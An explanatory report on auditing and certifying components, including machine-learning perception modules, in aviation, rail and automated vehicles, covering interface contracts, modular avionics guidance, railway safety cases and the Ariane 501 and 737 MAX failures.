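# Auditing and certifying the components of AI systems in high-risk domains

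## What it means to audit or certify one component

Aircraft, trains, cars and medical devices consist of parts from many firms, and before the public may use the finished product, someone usually has to show that it is acceptably safe, mainly through auditing and certification. Some of these parts now contain machine learning, so their behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A component, also called a module in some of the literature, is a bounded part of a system with a defined interface. The integrator is the organisation that builds components into a complete system and is responsible for the result.

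Suppose a driverless shuttle bus carries people around a business park at up to 8 metres per second (29 km/h). The bus's manufacturer, the integrator, buys an obstacle detector from a specialist supplier. The detector consists of a camera, a small computer and a neural network that marks people, vehicles and other objects in the bus's path. Anyone assessing whether the detector is good enough can look at seven things.

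- The data: whether the training images cover the conditions on the park's roads, and whether the people who labelled them did it properly. A missing or badly placed box around an object can damage performance, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the work of a US expert committee.
- The training process: how the supplier set its accuracy target, and whether a separate team collected the test data.
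- The trained model: how often it errs in each kind of scene, and whether it has learned a shortcut. The committee mentions a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background.
- The deployed software and hardware: whether the network behaves on the small computer as it did in the laboratory.
- The interface: what goes in, what comes out, how fast, and what happens after a fault.
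- The supplier's organisation: its quality system, its records and its handling of defects and changes.
- The installed system: the detector on the bus, with that bus's brakes, other sensors and passengers.

An examiner at the supplier's premises can inspect everything except the installed system, which does not exist until the integrator bolts the detector to a bus. Much of the disagreement over component certification concerns how far installation can undermine conclusions that looked sound at the supplier's premises.

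The words for this checking have different meanings, though people use them interchangeably. Testing means running the detector and measuring what it does, such as how many of 10,000 pedestrians it misses. An audit is a systematic examination of a product, process or organisation against stated criteria, and it produces findings. For example, an auditor might go through the labelling records and find that one team of labellers never had written instructions. Certification is a formal statement by an authorised or accredited body that something meets specified requirements. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021), a review of 217 papers, uses a definition that also requires a third party and written assurance. A supplier's own declaration is therefore not certification, though it can count as conformity assessment, the wider term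 for any procedure, including self-assessment, that shows that a product meets its requirements.

Accreditation applies to laboratories and certifiers. An accreditation body examines them and recognises them as competent for a certain kind of work. Legal approval is an authority's permission to sell, install or operate the product. A certificate may be a precondition for that permission, but it shows only that the product met the requirements it was assessed against. For example, a detector can hold a valid certificate for resistance to vibration and damp and still miss pedestrians at dusk.

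### Roles, and the life of one certificate

A certification regime divides the work among several roles. A rule-maker writes the legal requirement, usually in general terms, and standards bodies (in aviation, SAE and RTCA among others) write detailed methods. The supplier produces most of the evidence about the component, and the integrator does the same for the whole system. An assessor examines that evidence; in the EU this may be a notified body, an assessment organisation that a member state designates. An accreditor vouches for the assessor, and an authority grants, refuses or withdraws approval.

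One organisation can hold several roles. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for example, makes rules, assesses and approves. It also publishes means of compliance, which are methods it accepts for showing that a design meets a rule. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes such methods for the systems of large aeroplanes and lets manufacturers propose others.

The FAA's approval process for separate aircraft parts is an example of component certification. The agency publishes a Technical Standard Order (TSO), a minimum performance standard for one type of article, such as an altimeter, and a manufacturer applies for authorization to build to it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), whose relevant sections were unchanged in 2025, the applicant must let the FAA inspect its quality system, facilities, technical data and finished articles, and witness tests,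 including tests at the applicant's suppliers. If the FAA finds that the applicant complies, it issues the authorization, which approves both the design and the production.

Under the FAA's *Design Approval Holders Obligations Technical Standard Order Authorization Holders*, a manufacturer that holds a TSO authorization must keep complete and current technical data for each model, retain records, and mark every article with its own name, the part's identity and the TSO number. The authorization lasts until the holder surrenders it or the FAA withdraws or otherwise terminates it. Withdrawal ends that manufacturer's right to make the article under the TSO. If the FAA cancels the TSO itself, it issues no new authorizations, but existing holders may continue making the article.

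The FAA explains in *Technical Standard Orders (TSO)* that an article with a TSO authorization has met a minimum requirement "independent of the article's intended installation on an aircraft". The authorization does not give anyone the right to install the article, which requires a separate approval against the requirements for a particular aircraft model.

### How much rigour a component needs

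An assurance level specifies how rigorously a component must be assessed, based on how severe the consequences would be if it failed. For large aeroplanes, the FAA classifies failure conditions by their effects and sets a maximum average probability per flight hour for each class.

| Class | Typical effect | Ceiling per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, physical discomfort | About 10⁻³ |
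| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possible injuries | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ |

Testing alone cannot establish the failure rate in the bottom row, 10⁻⁹ per hour. If a component fails at a constant rate p per hour, the chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−pn). To rule out a rate above 10⁻⁹ with 95 per cent confidence, that chance has to fall to 0.05, which takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years. For hardware, engineers avoid such long tests by combining the known failure rates of several independent parts. This method does not work for design mistakes in software, because every copy contains the same ones from the start.

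For complex systems, the FAA therefore accepts development assurance, a disciplined process of defining requirements, checking that they are complete and correct, and verifying that the design meets them. The process is stricter when the possible effects are more severe. Aviation's software levels run from A, for software that could contribute to a catastrophe, down to E. Safety integrity levels, common in other industries, run from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest.

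The level depends on how the integrator uses the component. A missed detection may matter little if the shuttle's detector only sounds a chime for a human driver, but it can kill someone if the detector alone decides whether a driverless bus brakes. A supplier cannot determine the right level from its own product, so it has to learn the level from the integrator or choose one in advance and accept that some customers will need a higher one.

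Two further documents tie the evidence to a use. The operational design domain is the stated range of conditions in which a component or system is meant to work. For the shuttle, this is the park's paved roads in daylight, without fog or snow. An error rate means little without such a range. The safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. The integrator might claim that the shuttle stops for any pedestrian in plain view, argue that this follows if the detector reports in time and the brakes respond, and offer test reports for both conditions. A certificate for the detector would be part of the evidence that it reports in time.

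### A contract for the obstacle detector

An interface contract states what a component guarantees if stated assumptions about its inputs and surroundings hold. Computer scientists use such contracts to verify programs piece by piece. John Rushby's *Modular Certification* (2001) extended the method to certification. Rushby argued that verification shows that things work correctly, whereas certification must also show that they cannot go badly wrong while other things are already going wrong. His contracts therefore have abnormal clauses as well as normal ones. A contract for the shuttle's detector might read as follows, with illustrative figures.

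Assumptions, which the integrator must make true:

1. The bus carries the named camera, facing forward, 2 metres above the road, with a clean lens and a current calibration.
2. The bus drives on paved roads in daylight, without fog, snow or heavy rain, at no more than 8 metres per second.
3. The obstacle is a person, a cyclist, a vehicle or an object at least 50 centimetres high, and it is in plain view.
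4. No other software can alter the detector's memory or take its processor time.
5. Nobody changes the camera, the image processing or the trained model without a new assessment.

Guarantees in normal operation:

1. The detector reports an obstacle up to 30 metres ahead within 0.3 seconds, in at least 999 of 1,000 encounters.
2. The distance it reports is correct to within 1 metre.
3. It raises at most one false alarm in ten hours of driving.

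Guarantees in abnormal operation:

1. If the image is missing, frozen or too dark, the detector sends "no valid output" within 0.2 seconds, and never "path clear".
2. Every message carries a time stamp, so that the bus can recognise stale data and brake if the detector stops.

If a certifier approves the detector on these terms, the assumptions become conditions of use, which whoever installs or operates the component must meet. Some are hard to meet. Lee and colleagues observe that when an outside firm maintains a model, updates can arrive outside the system owner's control, so the owner can no longer freeze the configuration that the assessor approved. Rushby's term for the assumption about memory and processor time is partitioning. The underlying computer platform has to enforce it, because a failed program can't be relied on to stay within its own share. He also wants to rule out a domino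 effect. A fallback in one component may force a fallback in its neighbour, but the neighbour's fallback must not then degrade the first component further.

The integrator can use the contract to calculate the bus's stopping distance, which is vt + v²/2a for a speed v, a delay t before the brakes engage and a deceleration a. If the brakes respond 0.2 seconds after the detector's report, making the total delay 0.5 seconds, and slow the bus by 2.5 metres per second every second, then a bus travelling at 8 metres per second stops in 4 + 12.8 = 16.8 metres. This is well within the 30 metres that the detector covers. The contract doesn't cover a child who steps out from behind a parked van 10 metres ahead, so the integrator has to deal with that case by other means, such as a lower speed beside parked vehicles.

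The detector misses one obstacle in 1,000. If something stands in the bus's path ten times a day, that is about one miss every 100 days, so the integrator will want a second sensor. If a lidar, which measures distance with laser light, also misses one obstacle in 1,000, and the two sensors miss independently, both will miss the same obstacle once in a million encounters, or about once in 270 years. But spray from a wet road can blind a camera and a lidar at the same time, and neither supplier can rule that out for the pair. The FAA likewise expects aircraft manufacturers to consider multiple failures with a common cause.

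The system also has to detect when an assumption stops holding. A runtime monitor is a separate function that checks a component during operation and triggers a fallback when the component exceeds its limits. For example, a light sensor could make the shuttle slow down and stop at dusk. Unfamiliar objects are harder to detect. The National Academies recommend that every learned component have its own novelty detector, which raises an alarm at inputs the component cannot reliably process. Novelty detectors also make mistakes, and their measured error rates hold only if the novelties in the test resemble those the shuttle will meet later, which nobody can check before deployment.

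### Why regimes divide the work, and Leveson's objection

Rushby gives economic reasons for assessing a supplier's component separately, although an assessor could in principle examine only the finished bus. A supplier that sells the same function for several aircraft can write its certification argument once, and a manufacturer with several competing suppliers needs only a new integration argument for each. The saving is real only if the integration argument costs less than examining everything together and is no less safe. Separate assessment can also help when a bus maker employs nobody who can judge a neural network, or when a supplier would never show its training data to a customer but may show it to an assessor who has to keep it confidential.

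Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that no one can assess the safety of a component in isolation. "Safety is a system property, not a component property," she writes in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). An engineer can establish the reliability of a single valve, meaning the probability that it meets its specification over time and under given conditions, but whether the valve is safe depends on the plant around it. Leveson gives the example of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The people who planned the vessel, the harbour, the cargo and the schedule had each made sensible decisions with the information they had, but they did not see how those decisions would combine. DNV, which itself certifies equipment, takes the same position in *Safety assurance of complex systems Part 1*.

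The shuttle's detector illustrates her point. On a bus that travels at 15 metres per second, the stopping distance grows to 7.5 + 45 = 52.5 metres, and the same detector, though equally reliable, reports obstacles too late. The contract rules out this use because it limits the speed, but it covers only the problems its writers thought of. Rushby himself gives an example that counts against contracts. The normal interfaces between Concorde and its tyres were mechanical and thermal, but a disintegrating tyre could penetrate the fuel tanks in the wing by a route that crossed none of those interfaces. He concluded that modular certification in its most general form is infeasible, and defended it only for software functions that share a partitioned computer, where a faulty function can harm the others only by supplying bad data or doing its own job wrongly.

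Leveson's argument is decisive against certifying a detector as safe. It is weaker against certifying that the detector meets its contract, as long as the integrator must still show that the contract fits the bus. US aviation law already requires designers to consider systems and their components as installed, both separately and in relation to other systems.

Learned software makes a component's contract harder to check. In conventional development, each requirement leads to particular lines of code and particular tests, so an assessor can trace requirements to code and tests, and back again. According to Tambon and colleagues, machine learning reverses this procedure by deriving the rules from data, so the specification must also cover the data and the learning process. The National Academies treat the set of training examples as the specification of a learned component. That specification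 is always incomplete, because nobody can photograph every possible street scene or knows how to define a person in terms of pixels. Aviation regulators have responded by assuring learned models and their data processing together, as a single "machine-learning constituent".

Checking then rests largely on measured error rates, which are high by the standards of the severity table. A National Academies committee compares the 5 per cent error rate considered excellent on ImageNet, a well-known image-recognition test, with the failure rates below 10⁻⁹ expected under standards for critical subsystems. The comparison is loose because the ImageNet figure counts errors per image, while a bus films the same pedestrian many times. Still, the committee considers the gap essentially impossible to close by statistical learning alone and concludes that designers will have to build systems that can act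 safely even when their perception is uncertain.

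## How avionics and railway regimes approve a part before the whole

Rushby defended modular certification for software that shares a partitioned computer. This arrangement, called integrated modular avionics (IMA), is now common on aircraft. On older aircraft each function has its own computer, so a fault in the fuel gauge's computer cannot spread to the autopilot's. In an IMA system several functions run as programs, called applications, on a shared computer, called the platform, and different firms may supply the platform and the applications. Sharing saves weight and wiring, but a single failure can disable several functions at once. In *AMC 20-170 Integrated modular avionics (IMA)* (2018), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore sets the goal that functions on the shared computer be as well isolated from one another as they would be on separate computers.

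### How partitioning keeps applications apart

Partitioning in time gives each program a fixed slot in a repeating cycle. On a platform with a 50-millisecond cycle, for example, the fuel gauge might get the first 10 milliseconds, the cabin-pressure controller the next 15 and a maintenance recorder the next 5, leaving 20 free. If the cabin-pressure program gets stuck in a loop, a timer interrupts it at the end of its 15 milliseconds and the recorder still starts on time.

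Memory partitioning relies on a processor circuit that checks every memory access. When the operating system switches applications, it loads the circuit with the addresses that the new application may use. The circuit then blocks writes to any other address, so a faulty cabin-pressure program cannot overwrite the fuel quantity.

Now the aircraft manufacturer adds a tyre-pressure monitor that needs 12 milliseconds per cycle. The monitor fits into the 20 milliseconds still free, and the three existing applications keep their time slots and memory, so their suppliers' test results remain valid. EASA calls a system composable if adding an application does not invalidate anything already verified about the others. Without this property, adding an application would mean reopening the approval of all the others.

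The isolation depends on a configuration table, the file that sets the slots and the memory limits. EASA expects manufacturers to treat this table as rigorously as the software that uses it. If a tool generates the table and nobody would otherwise notice the tool's mistakes, the manufacturer also has to qualify the tool, which means showing it is fit for the job.

Applications can also affect each other through parts of the processor that the table does not divide. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, and an application that starts with a cache full of its predecessor's data runs more slowly. The problem is harder on processors with several cores, because applications running at the same time compete for the same connection to memory. Engineers have to put an upper limit on these delays and allow for them in each slot.

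### The six tasks of DO-297

RTCA published its guidance on integrated modular avionics (IMA), DO-297, in 2005, and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued the equivalent ED-124 in 2007. The guidance divides the work into six tasks.

| Task | What someone has to show | What a later project can use |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Module acceptance | The module meets its own requirements, including those for partitioning | All of it, if the module is unchanged and the new use stays within its stated limits |
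| 2. Application acceptance | The application works on the module and keeps to the module's limits | The software evidence, if the hardware and the way of using the application are the same |
| 3. System acceptance | All the applications fit together and the configuration is right | Normally nothing, apart from some sealed units |
| 4. Aircraft integration | The system works and is safe on this aircraft | Nothing |
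| 5. Change | Which parts a change affects, and that they still comply | Evidence about the parts that the change does not affect |
| 6. Reuse | An accepted module or application suits its new setting | This task carries the evidence from Tasks 1 and 2 into the new project |

A supplier might sell a computing module with its operating system first to a maker of business jets and later to a maker of helicopters. For Task 1, the supplier shows that the module meets its requirements and documents the module's usage domain, an exhaustive list of the settings, rules and other conditions that a user must respect for it to keep performing as specified. One rule might be that no application may disable the timer.

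In Task 2, the supplier of the fuel gauge works out how much time and memory the application needs and shows that the application stays within the usage domain. In Task 3, the integrator checks that all the applications together stay within the usage domain and that the configuration table gives each one the resources it needs. Task 4, installing the system in the jet, differs little from installing any other avionics. The FAA will not accept an application until it has accepted the modules on which the application depends.

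Under the FAA's *Integrated Modular Avionics Development, Verification, Integration, and Approval Using RTCA/DO-297* (2013), an accepted component can go into a later project without a fresh FAA review of its compliance data if the component is unchanged, the new use stays within the recorded limits, and the FAA engineer on the new project has no concerns. So the helicopter maker need not repeat the reviews of the operating system's requirements and code, or the tests that showed the partitions work. It still needs its own configuration table, timing checks with its own applications, a safety assessment for the helicopter, and ground and flight tests.

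The helicopter maker cannot reuse some evidence that looks reusable. A helicopter vibrates differently from a jet, and wherever the module's environmental tests do not match the new installation, the maker has to justify the difference or test again. Software evidence carries over only if the software runs on the same target hardware and does the same job in operation. The FAA observed that chips change so fast that the second customer will probably have a different one, and that a processor from the same family does not automatically count as the same. With a new chip, the maker has to show again how the software meets every objective.

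If the supplier did not develop the module for reuse and has no acceptance letter for it, the FAA wants the next customer to treat it as a new component.

### Letters, authorisations and who may rely on them

American and European regulators disagree about how to record that a part has passed. Under its 2013 arrangement, the FAA offers an optional acceptance letter for a module or an application, but never for a whole IMA system or its installation. It normally issues the letter after certifying the aircraft for which the part was developed, although an operating system or a generic power-supply module may get one sooner. The FAA can cancel the letter if, for example, the part contributes to an accident or is found to be based on faulty requirements. Cancellation stops further reuse but does not ground aircraft that already carry the part. The FAA has to issue an airworthiness directive,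 a binding order to operators, to ground them.

EASA does not issue such letters, and credit it has granted to a part within one aircraft's certificate does not formally count towards another's. Formal credit comes only from a European technical standard order authorisation, the counterpart of the FAA's authorization for separate articles. An authorisation for a bare module covers Task 1. Another type covers a module together with its applications, and its credit extends through Task 3 if the supplier has closed the unit to further applications. The applicant for the aircraft's certificate must still show that the unit suits the aircraft. The applicant may also reuse old evidence without an authorisation, but must then review it and take full responsibility for it.

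The FAA's undated draft *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)*, written to replace its 2013 circular, would adopt nearly the same scheme. Formal credit would again come only from authorisations for modules and for units with applications.

### Software sold without a computer

An operating system sold on its own could not get a technical standard order, because these orders apply to avionics functions and their hardware, as a Honeywell certification manager explained in Aviation Today's *Reusable Software Components* (2005). A supplier could either resubmit all its evidence for every aircraft or trace the evidence back through an earlier approval and argue that it was still valid. There was no procedure for transferring accepted evidence from one company's project to another's.

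The FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (Advisory Circular 20-148, 2004) filled this gap. It applies to operating systems, software libraries, communication protocols and similar parts. It was written around DO-178B, the software standard then in force. That standard has since been revised as DO-178C, but the FAA still listed the circular as active in January 2026.

DO-178B sets objectives, up to 66 for the most critical software. For each, the supplier states whether it claims full, partial or no credit, what it assumes about the integrator's use, which documents support the claim and what remains for the integrator to do. Full credit means the integrator has nothing left to do. Any remaining work makes the credit partial, however precisely the supplier has described that work.

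The supplier must hand over:

- the requirements, design description, source code and executable code, with a record of the exact configuration;
- the plan that states the credit claimed for each objective;
- a description of the interfaces, including how much time and memory the software needs;
- installation procedures and limitations;
- the test cases, test procedures and results, especially for tests that the integrator must repeat;
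- known problems that remain open, with an analysis of their possible effects on safety;
- a short data sheet that brings together the functions, assumptions and limitations.

A supplier can protect its source code by placing it in escrow, which gives the customer access without a copy. The FAA must still be able to inspect all the data. Aviation Today reported that an integrator could take credit for the supplier's work without necessarily seeing it. This is true of code in escrow, but the integrator must still check every assumption the credit depends on.

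Many of the remaining tasks are impossible for any supplier to do in advance. The operating system's supplier does not know the aircraft's requirements, so it usually cannot show that the operating system's requirements agree with them. It also usually cannot measure timing and memory use with the customer's applications, trace how data passes between those applications, or confirm that the partitions hold on the customer's computer. The FAA leaves these tasks, and tests on the aircraft, to the integrator.

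The FAA writes the acceptance letter only after it has approved a product that contains the software, so the first customer must complete a whole project with the operating system before the letter exists. The FAA expected this first project to need extra resources and later ones to need fewer, but gave no figures. The letter covers one version, and any change requires a new acceptance. The supplier must keep a list of all its customers and share reports of problems in service, because a fault found on one aircraft may also be present on others.

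### Railway signalling under EN 50129

Railways separate the product more cleanly from its first use. EN 50129, the European standard for safety-related electronic signalling systems (CENELEC, last revised in 2018), distinguishes three kinds of safety case. A generic product safety case covers a piece of equipment regardless of where it will be installed. A generic application safety case covers a class of uses, such as a railway's standard design for single-track lines. A specific application safety case covers one installation, such as the signalling at a particular station, and deals separately with the design and the equipment as physically installed.

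An axle counter is a typical generic product. Sensors on the rail at each end of a section of track count the wheels that enter and leave. If the counts match, the section is empty, and the interlocking, the system that prevents conflicting train movements, can let the next train in. The dangerous failure is reporting the section empty when a train is in it. At safety integrity level 4, the strictest, the tolerable rate for this failure is between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ per hour.

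The supplier's safety case has six parts: a definition of the product, a quality management report, a safety management report, the technical evidence, references to the safety cases of any equipment the product depends on, and a conclusion. The technical part covers the effects of faults and of outside influences such as heat and electrical interference. It also lists the safety-related application conditions, the railway equivalent of conditions of use.

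Suppose the axle counter loses its count in a power failure and reports the section as occupied until somebody resets it. If a signaller resets it while a train is standing in the section, the counter will wrongly report empty track. The supplier cannot prevent this from inside the product, so it writes a condition that after a reset, no train may enter at normal speed until somebody has confirmed that the section is empty.

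The designers of the standard single-track layout can meet part of this condition by making the interlocking hold the signal at red after a reset until one train has passed through slowly, with its driver ready to stop short of any obstruction. But a person has to give the driver permission to pass the red signal, so the generic application's safety case adds the condition that the railway must have a procedure for authorising the slow run. The station's safety case then has to identify that procedure in the local operating rules and show that the signallers have been trained in it.

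EN 50129 requires the higher safety case to either fulfil each condition from the lower one or carry it forward among its own. A large project can collect hundreds of these conditions. The rule ensures that someone accounts for each one on paper, but a signaller may still fail to follow a required procedure.

### Taking the axle counter abroad

Cross-acceptance means that one authority's acceptance of a product also holds for other authorities, without further assessment. Under EN 50129, it is intended for generic products and generic applications. It does not apply to a specific application, since no two stations have the same tracks, trains and staff.

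When a railway in a second country buys the axle counter, its engineers do not have to analyse the circuit faults, verify the software or examine the supplier's quality system again, but they do have to compare their railway's conditions with the original ones. Their trains may have smaller wheels, which pass the sensor differently, or magnetic brakes that disturb it. Stray currents from electric trains may be stronger, and the local rules may let a signaller reset the counter without a slow run.

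CENELEC's 2007 guide to cross-acceptance sets out the same procedure in general form. The applicant starts from a credible safety case in the original setting, describes the new setting, lists the differences, adapts the product or the operating rules where necessary, and shows that the adaptations control the added risk. If the applicant leaves a difference off the list, no later step will identify it.

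EU law sets a similar limit in Implementing Regulation 402/2013, which establishes a common method for assessing railway risks. A second assessment body may not call an earlier safety assessment report into question, but only if the applicant shows that the system will work under the same functional, operational and environmental conditions and that the earlier assessment used equivalent criteria for acceptable risk. The helicopter maker faces much the same test when it reuses a computing module from a business jet.

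### Safety manuals for parts in general

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has an equivalent for suppliers in any industry. A supplier that claims its product meets parts of the standard calls it a compliant item and must provide a safety manual. For hardware, the manual describes how the item can fail, how often, and which failures its own diagnostics detect. The integrator can use these failure rates in its calculation for the whole system. Software has no such rates, so the manual identifies the exact version, permitted configurations, known faults and constraints on use.

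The manual also gives a systematic capability from 1 to 4, a grade for how well the supplier has guarded against design mistakes. The grade is valid only if the integrator follows the manual. A supplier whose part has a capability of 3 has therefore not delivered a function at safety integrity level 3, although buyers might read it that way. Car-part suppliers face a similar problem with a "safety element out of context", which they develop against assumed requirements before they know which vehicle will use it.

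### Which preconditions a learned component lacks

All these arrangements assume that the supplier can describe fully enough what the part does, that the integrator can keep it from interfering with neighbouring parts, and that the version in use is the one that was assessed.

A learned component can meet the assumption about interference. The timer and the memory circuit work the same way for a neural network as for a fuel gauge. A partition can therefore stop an obstacle detector from overwriting the brake controller's memory, but not from reporting a clear path when a cyclist is there. For conventional software, the main protection against such wrong output is evidence that the program meets its requirements.

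A learned component falls short here because its requirements cannot be traced to particular lines of code. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at two helicopter makers and an avionics firm, describe another problem. Structural coverage, which shows whether tests have exercised all of a program's code, has little value for a neural network because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can give 100 per cent coverage. An assessor could therefore receive all the documents AC 20-148 requires and still learn little about how the network handles an unfamiliar input. Aviation's draft standard for machine learning would add a separate layer of work for learned models, much as DO-297 did for IMA.

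A supplier can freeze a trained model and give it a version number like any other software. But the National Academies committee concluded that systems working in open surroundings, where new kinds of vehicle or object keep appearing, need a continuing cycle of data collection and retraining. Under the FAA's rules for reusable software, each retrained version would need a new acceptance. When engineers change a line of conventional code, they can often limit the new work to the functions that the change affects. But retraining can alter all of a model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, so the old evidence may no longer hold for any part of the model. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA's guidance calls for an impact analysis even if only the computer running the model changes, and that the earlier certification does not automatically carry over.

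The usage domain is also harder to define. An axle counter's safety case can give the smallest permitted wheel in millimetres, and a railway can measure its wheels. The supplier of the shuttle's obstacle detector can likewise specify the camera's height and the bus's top speed. But the detector also needs scenes that resemble its training images closely enough, and the bus maker cannot check that with a simple physical measurement.

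## Three accidents that checks on separate parts did not prevent

Engineers who reuse an avionics module or an axle counter have to compare its new surroundings with the old ones. Three well-documented cases involved a rocket, an airliner and an automated test car, and only the car used machine learning. In each case, engineers had good evidence about a part, but the evidence did not hold for the system around it.

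### Ariane 501: a guidance unit from an older rocket

On 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course on its first flight, broke up and exploded. This happened about 40 seconds into the flight sequence, at a height of about 3,700 metres. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the error arose in software that served no purpose after lift-off.

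The software ran in the inertial reference system, a unit that used gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer to work out which way the rocket was pointing and how it was moving. The unit sent its results to the main computer, which steered by swivelling the engine nozzles. Ariane 5 carried two identical units, one active and one on standby, and their design was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

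Before launch, each unit has to align itself by finding the vertical and true north. On earlier Ariane rockets this took 45 minutes or more, so engineers let the alignment software run for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode. That way, a brief stop late in the countdown would not force them to start again. This was useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that the rocket's software would match its predecessor's. The alignment software therefore ran for about the first 40 seconds of flight. The failure then happened in four steps.

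1. The alignment software calculated a value that depended on horizontal velocity. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value grew much larger than it ever had before.
2. The software converted the value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The value was too large, and the conversion caused an error.
3. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The standby unit shut down, and about 0.05 seconds later the active unit did the same.
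4. The active unit sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and the aerodynamic forces tore off its boosters.

While designing the software, engineers had looked for dangerous conversions and found seven variables that could cause this error. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent, reasoning that these values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. For the velocity-related value, this was true on Ariane 4 but not on Ariane 5, which followed a different trajectory. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked the reasoning against the new trajectory, which the project partners had jointly agreed to leave out of the unit's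 specification. The supplier could therefore meet the specification in full without showing that the unit would survive the flight.

The shutdown rule was meant for random hardware faults, which rarely occur in both units at once, but this fault was a design mistake that both units shared.

The board identified two tests that could have revealed the problem. One was to run the unit through a simulated Ariane 5 countdown and flight, feeding it artificial accelerometer signals while a turntable reproduced the rocket's rotation. Nobody had done this, although the supplier had tested the unit against environmental stresses beyond those expected on Ariane 5.

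The other opportunity came in the closed-loop simulations of the complete flight, in which the computer's commands change the simulated rocket's motion and the new motion feeds back to the computer. The tests used much of the real equipment, but software models replaced the two inertial units. The project had planned to include the real units but dropped them in 1992 because they were considered fully qualified, the test electronics could not match their precision, only a model could simulate their failures, and they worked in steps of 1 millisecond while the simulation used steps of 6 milliseconds. The board accepted these arguments as technically valid but still saw a "definite risk" in treating a critical unit as validated because it had passed its own tests or flown on Ariane 4. After the accident, engineers ran the unit's software with the trajectory of the actual flight and reproduced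 the failure.

The board wanted suppliers of all mission-critical devices to declare any operating limits that result from how the devices are built, much like a railway supplier's application conditions. If the inertial unit's documentation had included the largest horizontal velocity it could handle, someone could have compared that figure with the velocity expected on the planned flight.

### The 737 MAX: an unchanged sensor with a new function

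Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) records that Lion Air flight 610 came down about twelve minutes after take-off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 about six minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The first crash killed 189 people and the second killed 157.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s. The larger engines tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Boeing countered this partly with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. MCAS activated only when the autopilot was off and the flaps were up. Pilots could interrupt it with the trim switches on their control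 wheels, but if the measured angle was still high five seconds later, MCAS started again.

The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but a high reading from either one was enough to trigger MCAS. In its review of the redesigned aircraft, the FAA (2022) listed the use of a single sensor, the repeated commands and the extent of MCAS's control over the stabiliser as separate safety issues.

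On both accident flights the left sensor gave a false high reading. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), which draws on the preliminary accident reports, puts the difference between the two sensors at about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flight and 59 degrees on the Ethiopian one. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew kept countering it but did not fully correct the last few inputs. A different crew had met the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight, switched off the electric trim and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew apparently switched it off too, but the aircraft was already so far out of trim that they had to keep pulling on the control column. Half a minute before impact the electric trim was evidently back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

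The certification work had not raised the possibility of a faulty sensor setting off MCAS. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, attributes this partly to the rules for new versions of existing aircraft. A manufacturer has to reassess whatever it changes and whatever the change affects. The angle-of-attack sensing system was the same as on the previous 737, and nothing new on the MAX affected how it worked, so it fell outside the reassessment. But a false reading could now move the stabiliser, so the old evidence about the sensor's failures was inadequate. JATR recommended that manufacturers also examine the areas "affecting a change".

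### How the hazard assessment fell behind the design

Boeing first designed MCAS for steep turns at high speed. A military tanker based on the Boeing 767 already had a version, and Boeing's engineers did not consider the function new. In March 2016, after flight tests showed unacceptable behaviour near a stall, Boeing decided to extend MCAS to low speeds. The letter accompanying JATR's findings says MCAS evolved from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

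The written safety assessment covered Revision C of the software requirements, which contained only high-speed values. Revision D added low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. JATR found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software after Revision C. Pilots did evaluate the larger function in a motion simulator, according to the NTSB, and Boeing concluded that its hazard class should stay the same.

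Boeing classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two classes below "catastrophic". It gave this rating because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within one second and respond within another three. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it could move it by little more than 1 degree. The first automatic inputs on the accident flights lasted nine and ten seconds, enough for about 2.5 degrees.

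The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming and what to do about it. JATR found no studies that supported the figure, and several in which pilots took much longer, sometimes minutes. Boeing also assumed that the crew would restore the trim after each activation, so it concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one.

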